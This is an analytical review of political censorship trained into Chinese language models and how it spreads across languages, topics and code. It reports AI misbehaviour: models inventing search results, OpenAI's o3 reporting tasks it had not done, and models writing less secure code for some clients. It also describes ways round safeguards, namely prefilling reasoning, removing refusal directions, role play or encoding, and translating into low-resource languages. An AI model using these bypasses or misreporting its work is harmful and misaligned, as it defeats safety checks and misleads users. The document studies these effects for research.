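Ten examples made up 1% of the training set. Choosing them to cover more of the subject made a difference of five questions, which could easily be chance. Training on the same refusal every time, instead of the official line, made a much larger difference. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier for the model to memorise. It is also easier for a judge to recognise, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

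The training had little effect on the model's other abilities. With 30 Taiwan examples, it solved 406 of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 423 for a version trained on the 1,000 questions alone. Every version with Taiwan examples solved slightly fewer mathematics problems than the version without them, but the gap didn't grow with more examples, and scores on a set of hard science questions were slightly higher. A developer could add a constraint like this without ordinary benchmarks revealing it.

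Some of what the model did after training on the ten examples may have come from earlier training. In Frank's tests, Qwen2.5-7B already gave mostly propaganda when asked in Chinese. It could probably already produce the official line on Taiwan, and the ten examples may only have taught it to do so in English. A model that hadn't already learned the official line might need more examples.

The new questions came from the same collection as the training examples, and all were about Taiwan. The high rates show that the model's behavior extended to questions it hadn't trained on, but they don't show whether it had learned to react to the subject or to the word "Taiwan".

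### Beyond Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues therefore asked the same models 200 questions on ten other sensitive Chinese topics. The more Taiwan examples a model had trained on, the more answers it withheld on these topics too, though the effect was weaker than on Taiwan. This is hard to explain as a reaction to the word "Taiwan" alone.

The training data was equally consistent with withholding answers about Taiwan, about China or about politics, because the other 1,000 examples were mostly mathematics and science. Adding factual answers about topics such as Hong Kong might have kept the constraint narrower, but the experiment didn't include such examples.

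Whether this spread is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If an experimenter trained a model to restrict only its answers about Taiwan, withholding an answer about Tibet is an unintended effect. But a Chinese company that has to restrict both subjects would want the model to do this.

Training on censored examples, which paired the official line with empty reasoning, also affected answers to science questions. When Naseh and colleagues gave the models questions in biology, chemistry and physics, some responses contained an answer but no reasoning, and this became more common as the number of Taiwan examples rose. This effect is harder to see as useful, because these subjects have no political content.

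The answers weren't necessarily wrong. But reasoning before answering generally improves a model's answers, so a model that learns to skip this step because of a constraint could become less reliable on hard problems.

### What related models inherit

DeepSeek distilled six models from R1's outputs, using about 800,000 examples. In English, these models showed almost no sign of R1's constraint, which is surprising if ten examples can install one. The table shows how other models handled the 10,030 prompts from Naseh and colleagues, all of which R1 had failed to answer.

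| Model | Relation to R1 | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Contributed to R1's training | 1,344 (13.4%) |
| Six distilled models | Trained on R1's outputs | 15 to 30 each (0.15% to 0.30%) |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba's reasoning model | 13 clear refusals (0.13%) |

The Taiwan experiment makes it unlikely that the distilled models were too small to learn the constraint, because its model was about the same size as the smaller ones. More probably, the 800,000 examples included very few censored answers. DeepSeek would have needed about 8,000 of them to match the 1% share in the Taiwan experiment.

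A few may have been included by accident. In most cases where a distilled model withheld an answer, it wrote some reasoning and then refused, usually when asked about the Tiananmen killings. In one response, the model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning before refusing.

On this account, distillation passes on what the examples show, not everything the original model would do. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment that is consistent with this. CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It expected the new model to inherit some censorship through "subliminal learning", in which a trait passes between models through examples that don't mention it. But while DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, the new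 model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. This is a single published example from a company that sells distilled models, although it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models.

In Chinese, however, Frank's reviewers found propaganda in most of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the six distilled models. It started out as a Qwen model, so it could have learned the official line from Qwen's training instead of R1's outputs. Putting the same questions in Chinese to the two distilled models that started out as Llama models would help separate these explanations, because a Llama model that gave the official line just as often would probably have learned it from R1.

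The low English rates also exclude some kinds of steering. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock replies, so they would not have counted answers in which a distilled model used its own words to frame the facts in the government's favour.

A model can also be more constrained than the one it was developed from. DeepSeek developed R1 from DeepSeek-V3, and R1 is far more constrained. A model's ancestry is therefore a poor guide to how constrained it is. The examples in its latest round of training seem to matter more.

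Tiananmen is the partial exception. It accounted for most of V3's 48 outright refusals, most of QwQ's 13 and most of the failures in the distilled models. Developers may have taken particular care to train refusals on this topic, or such refusals may be so common in training data that even a lightly constrained model learns them.

### Training the constraint out

Further training can also weaken a constraint. Willison reported in June 2024 that Leonard Lin had tested retrained versions of Qwen2 called Dolphin and found little or no sign of the original model's censorship.

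Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 more systematically. It identified about 300 censored topics, wrote a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages, and released the retrained model as R1-1776. R1-1776 withheld no answers when Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 English prompts.

Its answers weren't always accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared them with answers from the original R1, which they got to respond by supplying the first few words of its reasoning. Across 600 prompts, GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time.

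In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims. The retraining may have taught the model to connect Chinese dissidents with the most famous events. That would be spillover in the opposite direction. However, the judges had to assess claims about some obscure people, and Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's method with their own.

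Their own method, which starts R1's reasoning for it, needed no retraining and got full answers to 97.86% of the prompts, sometimes after several attempts. R1's censorship therefore depends heavily on how its response begins. Perplexity's 40,000 training prompts may have worked partly by teaching the model to reason before answering, in which case far fewer might have been enough.

More recent projects have retrained Alibaba's models. Hirundo, an AI security company, reports that its version of Qwen3.6 gave censored or government-aligned answers to 2.8% of sensitive questions, compared with 89.8% for the original. Nous Research, a Texas AI lab, removed most of the propaganda from Qwen3.8-27B's answers with about 52.8 million tokens of additional training. That is tiny compared with pre-training, and according to Cybernews, Nous concluded that the bias was shallow and that Alibaba had added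 it late in training.

*Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* reports that Nous used 803 test prompts on seven subjects, including free speech, democracy and the environment. Most of the propaganda disappeared, but the average score for factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Nous acknowledged that it hadn't removed all of the original attitudes.

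Ozerov reached a similar conclusion from tests at Vals AI, which wasn't selling a retrained model. Some retrained Qwen models leaned less towards the Chinese government than the originals and endorsed its positions less often, but the original lean "can still creep out".

The claim that the constraint is shallow needs qualifying, because retraining a model on political questions can change its political answers while leaving the same attitudes in its answers on other subjects. A company that tests its retrained model only on questions like those it trained on would miss these remaining attitudes, just as a developer could miss gaps in the original constraint.

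Nous also found an apparent Chinese lean in an American model. It had planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the retraining, but found that the model already reflected Chinese values too strongly, so it chose Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Nous doesn't know for certain what caused Nemotron's lean. Training data written by Chinese models or ordinary Chinese web text could explain it.

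### Weaker code for some clients

Political training could also affect nonpolitical work. Ozerov found that some models doing routine tasks inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model was among them, so this can happen without censorship training. A more serious claim is that Chinese models write less secure software when the prompt names a client the Chinese government dislikes.

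The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It ran R1 without any service filter on 50 programming tasks, giving it each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions described different clients, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. An AI judge then looked for security flaws in the responses. A person checked 85 of them and found that the judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

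R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time when the prompt contained none of these descriptions, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points.

Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs and the programs are independent, a rise of 8 points would occur by chance in one or two of the other 120 versions, so the Tibet example alone is weak evidence. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure. This is stronger evidence if each result combines several kinds of client.

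R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Sometimes it planned the program in detail in its reasoning before refusing. These refusals show that the constraint extends to programming tasks, but DeepSeek may have intended R1 to refuse to help a banned group. Flawed code is harder to explain as a policy, because the user still gets the program.

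CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned negative associations with certain names, and that these associations made its work worse in general. It compares this with "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes a study in *Nature* that found this effect in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 after they were trained on a small harmful dataset.

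CrowdStrike's first results make it less certain that political censorship is the cause. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) reports that the affected groups included the Islamic State, so R1 may react to any client with a bad reputation, whether or not the Chinese government objects to it.

The other difficulty is that CrowdStrike found the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which withheld almost nothing in Naseh and colleagues' test. If both results are right, the model wrote worse code for certain clients while answering almost every political question about them. Either distillation passed on the negative associations but not the refusals, or the weaker code has little to do with the constraint.

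### Code for American clients

Two later tests used American government and defence clients. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026) describes Hirundo's test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The table gives the largest effect Booz Allen reported and Hirundo's main comparison.

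| Test | Clients compared | How testers found flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | US government agency and no named client | Several scoring methods | Vulnerability score 130% higher for the agency |
| Luria, Qwen3-Coder | US and Chinese defence contractors | Working attacks on each program | 70% of programs vulnerable for the US client, 59% for the Chinese one |

The American clients make the results harder to attribute to a constraint on forbidden topics. Chinese rules give a developer a reason to restrict what a model says about Tibet, but they don't forbid helping an American company with a login page. An effect on American clients would either be a much wider spillover or have a different cause.

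Booz Allen's results varied greatly between models. Vulnerability scores rose by 20% and 5% for two of the other Chinese models, did not change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude, meaning its code became more secure. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, according to the report's technical appendix. The testers repeated each prompt at most 15 times, so the 130% figure may compare just 15 programs with 15 others. *What's in America's Code?* describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment and says there is no proof that the flaws are intentional.

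Booz Allen also asked for software that US agencies might use against Chinese interests, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers, and for matching software aimed at Russia. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) matches the refusal rates to the models: 80% for MiniMax M2.5, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 2% for Claude. Some of the Chinese models do seem to refuse according to a program's political purpose, but none did so every time, although the appendix claims that they always refused the Chinese version and complied with the Russian one.

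Hirundo's test has a better measure of security. Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to write a website where users store private secrets, and counted a program as vulnerable only if an attack on it succeeded. It collected 190 programs for each client. The percentages in the table, from *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), differ by 11 points with a margin of error of about 10, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 21 points.

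Luria reports two other gaps. When the client was a group promoting democracy in Hong Kong, the programs exposed users' secrets to other users 28% more often. When the prompt also asked for secure code, programs for the American contractor were 27% more likely to be vulnerable than those for a neutral client. But each of the three results uses a different comparison, and the Hong Kong one also uses a different measure of security. With four kinds of client and two measures, many comparisons were possible, and some would probably show a gap by chance.

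After Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, all three gaps disappeared. Luria takes this as proof that the alignment caused them. But a gap that arose by chance would also tend to disappear when Hirundo tested a new set of programs, and any retraining might change how the model writes code. In the honesty experiments described earlier, training on ordinary instructions also made censored models more truthful. To support Luria's claim, Hirundo would need to retrain another copy of Qwen3-Coder on unrelated material and show that its gaps remained.

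All three companies have a commercial interest in these findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen promotes its ability to test AI models and wants the US government to ban Chinese ones, and Hirundo promotes its retrained version of the model it criticises. Their tests only partly replicate one another. Booz Allen reused the format of CrowdStrike's system prompts and one of its tasks, but tested newer models, and its main result concerned a US agency instead of Tibet. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American clients, but their measures differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects.

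The Taiwan experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could take a model with no Chinese political constraint, train one copy to withhold answers about Taiwan, and give another copy the same amount of unrelated training. They could then ask both copies to write programs for Taiwanese and other clients, and attack the programs to find weaknesses. If only the constrained copy wrote weaker code for Taiwanese clients, the constraint would be the likely cause.

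## What inconsistency does and does not show about narrow training

When a model withholds an answer in Chinese and gives it in English, it is tempting to conclude that its training was shallow, and that safety training must be shallow too. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. The two versions of the question ask the same thing.
2. The model understands both.
3. The developer meant the constraint to cover both.
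4. So the model learned a rule tied to cues, such as the language or the wording, and not to meaning.
5. Other constraints that developers train in the same way, such as refusals of dangerous requests, will fail in the same way.

Step 4 follows only if the first three steps hold for the same pair of questions, and few of the pairs researchers have tested satisfy all three.

### Same question, same understanding

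For most translations and paraphrases, the first premise is reasonable. A translation can shift a question's tone, but that doesn't explain why a model would give a full account of the Tiananmen killings in one language and refuse in another. A subtler objection is that a question implies an audience. A museum guide may explain the same event differently to children and to historians, and a model might treat a question in Chinese as a request for the account that Chinese readers know. But a different audience can only justify a change of emphasis. It doesn't make a false statement true or explain why a model would say it can't answer.

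The second premise holds where a model has shown that it understands. GLM-Z1 answered accurately in English, and its Chinese developer surely trained it to read Chinese, so it almost certainly understood the questions it refused. The premise is weakest for encoded questions, which the small models in Frank's tests may never have understood. DeepSeek's chatbot did begin to answer encoded questions, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes.

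### What the developer wanted

Chinese law doesn't divide users by language. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the national standard applies to anyone in China who provides generative services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It covers an English question typed into such a service in Shanghai, but not a Chinese question typed into a downloaded model in Toronto. Taken literally, the standard gives a company that serves the mainland a reason to constrain both languages.

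A developer that wants to satisfy the regulator at home and compete abroad, however, could reasonably train a model to be strict in Chinese and freer in English. Foreign customers can choose from many models that discuss Tiananmen, and refusing to do so makes a model less attractive to them. A downloaded model has no information about its user's location unless someone states it, so the language of the question is often the best available clue. ChinaTalk also warns that enforcement may differ from the text of the standard.

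Some results fit a policy aimed at Chinese speakers. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek's moral judgements with those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek differed most from the others on Mandarin scenarios involving institutional themes such as corruption and governance. It did not differ significantly on other Mandarin scenarios. The paper attributes this pattern to political moderation, although Chinese training text about institutions could also produce it.

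Other results don't fit. DeepSeek's R1 withheld almost as many answers in English as in Chinese, and four Chinese models distinguished requests about China from requests about other countries more sharply in English. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company might restrict its model more than it needs to if it risks a penalty for content it fails to block but loses little by blocking too much. The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation does limit excessive refusals, but only on one of its three banks of questions.

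The word "meant" also covers two different cases. One company might train its model to withhold answers using only Chinese examples, and stop when the model passes the audit. Another might use the same examples but add factual answers to the same questions in English. Both models could end up withholding answers in Chinese and giving them in English. The first case would show that a constraint taught in one language failed to spread to another, even if the company doesn't mind, while the second would show only that the model learned both sets of examples.

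The argument therefore depends on training having contained no examples that countered the constraint in English, not on whether the developer wanted it to apply there. Chinese developers don't publish the training examples that would show whether this was so. No model is likely to meet this condition fully, because ordinary instruction training includes many helpful answers to factual questions in English.

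Disguised questions give clearer evidence of what a developer wanted. Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* describes DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Huawei said the model was nearly 100% successful at blocking common harmful content, including politically sensitive topics, toxic speech and incitement to crime. The success rate fell to 40% when testers disguised the requests with scenarios, role play or encoding. Huawei counted the remaining 60% as failures, so it must have wanted the model to block disguised requests too. The figures don't separate politics from other harms, and they can't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba wanted.

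Few cases satisfy the first three premises. With translations, outsiders don't know what the developer intended or what examples it used. With encodings, the models that researchers have studied closely may not have understood the question. Ordinary rewording in a single language satisfies all three premises, but it rarely changed DeepSeek's position on China. Liu and colleagues got much larger effects from rewording, but their automated search could make up to 64 attempts on each refused request.

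### Reacting to a concept in a particular context

Even a flip that met all three conditions wouldn't show that a model reacts to cues instead of meaning, because a learned rule can use both. The table lists three rules a model might have learned from Chinese examples and what each predicts.

| What the model learned | New sensitive subject, asked in Chinese | Familiar subject, asked in English |
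|---|---|---|
| React to certain Chinese words | Answers | Answers |
| React to the concept in any language | Withholds | Withholds |
| React to the concept, but only in Chinese | Withholds | Answers |

A model that answers in English could be following either the first rule or the third. Asking it about a new subject in Chinese would show which.

Two results suggest that the models learn more than a simple list of words. Probes that Frank trained on five sensitive subjects usually recognised a sixth, and the model that Naseh and colleagues trained on Taiwan also withheld some answers about other Chinese topics. However, the probes measure recognition rather than behaviour, and the Taiwan model answered in English.

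The best behavioural evidence is the effect of collective-action potential, which raised refusals by almost the same amount in English and Chinese. The requests covered many kinds of activity and were translated, so no single word could produce the effect. It was much smaller for non-political requests such as organising a charity book drive, which involves much of the same vocabulary as organising a petition. This makes it less likely that a model simply learned a list of activities in each language, but the comparison included only a dozen non-political requests and can't rule that out.

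The effect of the country is weaker evidence that the model responds to a concept, because a model that responded only to a list of Chinese place names would behave in much the same way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama suggests a mixture of broad and narrow concepts. The feature they named "CCP alignment" responds to text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. They also found separate features in Qwen for Hong Kong's political status, relations between Taiwan and China, and Chinese lending to developing countries. The researchers are unlikely to have imposed these categories, because they searched for differences between the models without specifying in advance what to look for. But the features could come from the Chinese text in Qwen's pre-training as well as from censorship training.

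Some refusals, however, depend on features unrelated to meaning. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models harmful requests with and without the markers that normally follow a user's message. Without the markers, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-7B, although the wording of the requests was identical.

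A cue can also cause a refusal when there is little reason for one. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested five Chinese models and five others. Merely telling the Chinese models that they had a dangerous persona appeared to trigger their safety training, while the other models tended to follow the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also explain how a model could recognise a subject by its meaning and still respond inconsistently. They found one direction in a model's internal activity for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell them apart, they gave models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asked whether the request could cause harm. A model normally answers no, and it still did when they pushed its activity along the refusal direction, but it tended to answer yes when they pushed along the harmfulness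 direction. Some methods of getting around safety training weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact, and retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed what it recognised as harmful.

Political constraints may work the same way, since GLM-Z1 recognised sensitive subjects almost perfectly in Frank's tests but refused questions about them only in Chinese. If so, step 4 is too strong, and it is more defensible to say that the model learned what to withhold partly by meaning and when to withhold it partly from features such as language and format.

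### Are political and safety constraints related?

Step 5 moves from politics to other constraints. Comparing the directions for both inside a model is one way to test whether they have anything in common. In the March study, Frank compared each model's direction for political sensitivity with a safety direction derived from about 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on subjects such as fraud, violence and drugs.

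The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the same multiplication that gives a model's activity along a direction, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Directions that point the same way score 1, opposite directions score −1, and directions at right angles (orthogonal directions) score 0. For example, (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 with (1, 0) and 0 with (−0.8, 0.6). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always score within 0.05 of zero.

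| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

In four of the models, the political and safety directions are nearly orthogonal throughout. In GLM-4, they almost coincide in the early layers and then separate.

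GLM's result depends on which political questions define the direction. When Frank used a broader set, covering eight topics with varying degrees of hostility, the similarity at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Frank suggests that Zhipu may reuse safety detection for some narrow political topics but not for political content in general. The estimate may also be unstable. When Frank resampled the political questions, the new directions had only 0.55 to 0.80 similarity to GLM's original one, compared with over 0.95 in most layers of Qwen3-8B. An earlier attempt with only eight pairs of safety requests was also unreliable, giving Yi a similarity of 0.83 where the larger set gave 0.06.

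Two constraints can have orthogonal directions and still depend on the same mechanism. Suppose two numbers describe a model's activity, one for political content and one for harmful content. The two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If a later layer refuses whenever the numbers add up to more than 5, a single mechanism produces both kinds of refusal, and breaking it removes both. Zhao and colleagues found something similar within safety training, where the harmfulness direction varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did.

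Frank thinks Qwen3-8B may have a shared mechanism, because removing its safety direction also affected political answers. In the 48 answers Frank sorted, the model still refused 35% of the time and evaded the question another 23%, although Frank describes the change as removing the censorship. None of the answers was fully accurate. Some of the refusals may come from tests in which the removal was weak. In GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, removing the safety direction barely changed the share of accurate answers, which went from 47% to 44%.

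A direction is also only the average difference between two groups of questions, and a model may use several directions, or a combination that no single direction captures. If the model mostly steered its answers to the political questions instead of refusing, the average would contain little of whatever produces a refusal.

More importantly, step 5 is about how constraints generalise, not where they are in the model. Even if two constraints have nothing in common inside a model, both could fail in translation because the developer trained them on examples in one language. The April study's encoding experiments are some evidence of a shared weakness, because the internal signal fell for both political questions and harmful requests. But no model received both kinds of prompt, and Frank says the experiments don't show how other trained behaviours work.

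### Do safety refusals carry over to other languages?

Safety refusals also vary by language, as they should if step 5 is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The table shows how often the models complied in four of those languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
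|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Political constraints usually vary by language in a different way from the safety refusals in the table. Qwen2.5-7B resisted harmful requests slightly less in Chinese than in English, but in Frank's tests its political constraint was much more visible in Chinese. Training that is generally weaker outside English can't explain both. R1's political constraint looks more like the safety refusals, because it was about equally strong in English and Chinese and weaker in Korean and Farsi.

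Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models by calculating a refusal direction from English requests and removing it. The models began to comply in the other languages too. Directions from Chinese, German and Thai worked almost as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refuse. The directions were also nearly parallel. These models seem to use one refusal mechanism across many languages.

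Wang and colleagues found that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones most clearly in English. They argue that in other languages the signal is often too weak to trigger the shared refusal mechanism. On this account, the model has learned a general refusal mechanism that receives weaker input in other languages, rather than a rule about English words.

However, their measure of separation is an imperfect guide to how often a model complies with harmful requests. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for more distinct groups. In Llama, it was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, although Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

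The shared direction works less well in some languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages with relatively little digital text. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

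Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This is fair for Bashkir, where removing the direction made the model comply less often in Bashkir itself, but it goes too far for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so that direction must contain part of the shared signal.

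These experiments used finished models, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains refusals in one language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama models from which others had removed the refusal direction, and used pairs of answers to train copies of these models to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. Some copies received 2,889 pairs in English, and others received the same number in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the share of new harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

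| Model | Test languages | Before training | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Six with more resources | 59.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama 8B | Six with fewer resources | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 70B | Six with more resources | 67.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 70B | Six with fewer resources | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone isn't enough. The larger model's results support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 20% of requests in Slovenian. But most of the effect carried over from English, and the smaller model did better in the less-resourced languages with English training than with all 12. The multilingual training also used 12 times as many examples, so its advantage in the larger model may come partly from the extra data.

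The experiment probably overstates how far a new constraint would spread. Meta had already trained these models to refuse in several languages before someone removed the direction, so the English examples may have restored an old behaviour rather than taught a new one. Even so, if refusals taught in one major language normally spread this well to others, the lack of any sign of a constraint in some Chinese models' English answers suggests that something in their training kept it from spreading.

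The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety training often degrades when it carries over from languages with a lot of text to languages with little. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that refusal is independent of language in some kinds of model but not in others. Other constraints can therefore fail across languages, as step 5 predicts, but how badly depends on the model, the languages and the training. A flip in a political answer therefore doesn't predict how much safety refusals will change.

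### Where the comparison breaks down

Political censorship also differs from most safety training in ways that could make it less consistent.

Political censorship training often has to work against what the model has already learned. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb withholds information but contradicts nothing. The official line on Xinjiang contradicts many accounts in the pre-training text, and the model has to give it instead of them. If post-training only partly overrides those accounts, the facts may reappear when the language or format changes. This applies mainly to steering and false statements, because a political refusal also withholds information without contradicting it.

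The targets of censorship are also unusually specific, and many are people, places and events with fixed names, such as Liu Xiaobo or Tiananmen. A developer can do well in an audit by training a model to react to those names, which does little to make the model learn anything more general. Dangerous requests vary much more, because someone can ask for help with fraud without using any particular name. The difference is one of degree, though, because the effect of collective-action potential shows that some political constraints go beyond names.

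Nobody outside the companies knows how much effort they put into the constraints. ChinaTalk notes that the national standard largely repeats a technical document from February 2024, so developers knew roughly what to expect. A company that trained its model just well enough to pass the audit would have had no reason to test it in Farsi or in code. The model's failures would then reflect the company's priorities rather than the limits of the training method.

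Huawei's result partly answers this objection. Huawei used 1,000 of its own chips to train DeepSeek-R1-Safe, yet the model blocked only 40% of disguised requests in Huawei's tests. Huawei also reported an overall score of 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than R1 and a large Qwen model on the same tests. But the number of chips doesn't show how long the training took or how many disguised examples it included.

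Liu and colleagues point out that governments like China's have reasons to tolerate some criticism, because it reveals local problems and corruption, while a developer gains nothing from that information and mainly wants to avoid penalties. A model that refuses harmless criticism may therefore serve its developer's interests well, even if it serves the state's badly. With dangerous requests, the developer, the government and most users broadly agree on what the model should refuse, so failures are easier to identify.

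### Censorship as a test of alignment methods

Some researchers nonetheless think censored models are an unusually good test of methods for finding out what a model knows or has learned to hide. The usual alternative is to train a model to lie or keep a secret, then check whether the methods detect it. Casademunt and colleagues argue that models trained this way may be poor substitutes for real ones, because the planted behaviour can be confined to a small part of the model and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method.

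Real models sometimes mislead their users even though nobody trained them to. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented search results, and OpenAI's o3, which reported finishing tasks it hadn't done. Cases like these are hard to study in large numbers. Censored Chinese models are easier to study because anyone can download them, and they regularly make false statements on subjects where researchers can check the facts.

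Frank similarly argues for using censored Chinese models to study how training changes a model. The forbidden subjects are known, and models that recognise them equally well respond in very different ways, from propaganda to accurate answers. Frank expects recognising a subject and choosing a response to be separate in the same way for safety rules, company policies and content moderation.

Frank says that researchers need to demonstrate the division rigorously in a second area before extending it beyond censorship. In a first attempt, Frank found a direction that separated eight prompts containing gender stereotypes from eight neutral ones, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. Frank interprets this as recognition without a trained response. However, the direction may have been inaccurate, since Frank's results show that eight pairs of prompts are too few to compare directions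 reliably.

Liu and colleagues can't tell from behaviour why the models' restrictions are so broad. Caution about the regulator, spillover from ordinary safety training, or the make-up of the training text could explain it. Each explanation has different implications for other constraints. For example, if the breadth comes from safety training, political refusals are partly safety refusals, and finding the same weakness in both would not be surprising.

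The choice of questions can also determine which method looks best. Casademunt and colleagues say they would have expected removing the refusal direction to easily outperform the other methods if they had chosen questions the models always refused. A ranking of methods from their test therefore applies to models that give false answers, and may not hold for models that refuse.

These objections matter less for testing lie detectors than for studying how far a constraint spreads beyond its training examples. Researchers can test a lie detector on Qwen3 without knowing how Alibaba trained it, because they only need to know which answers are false and whether the model has the facts. To study the spread, they would need to see the training examples.
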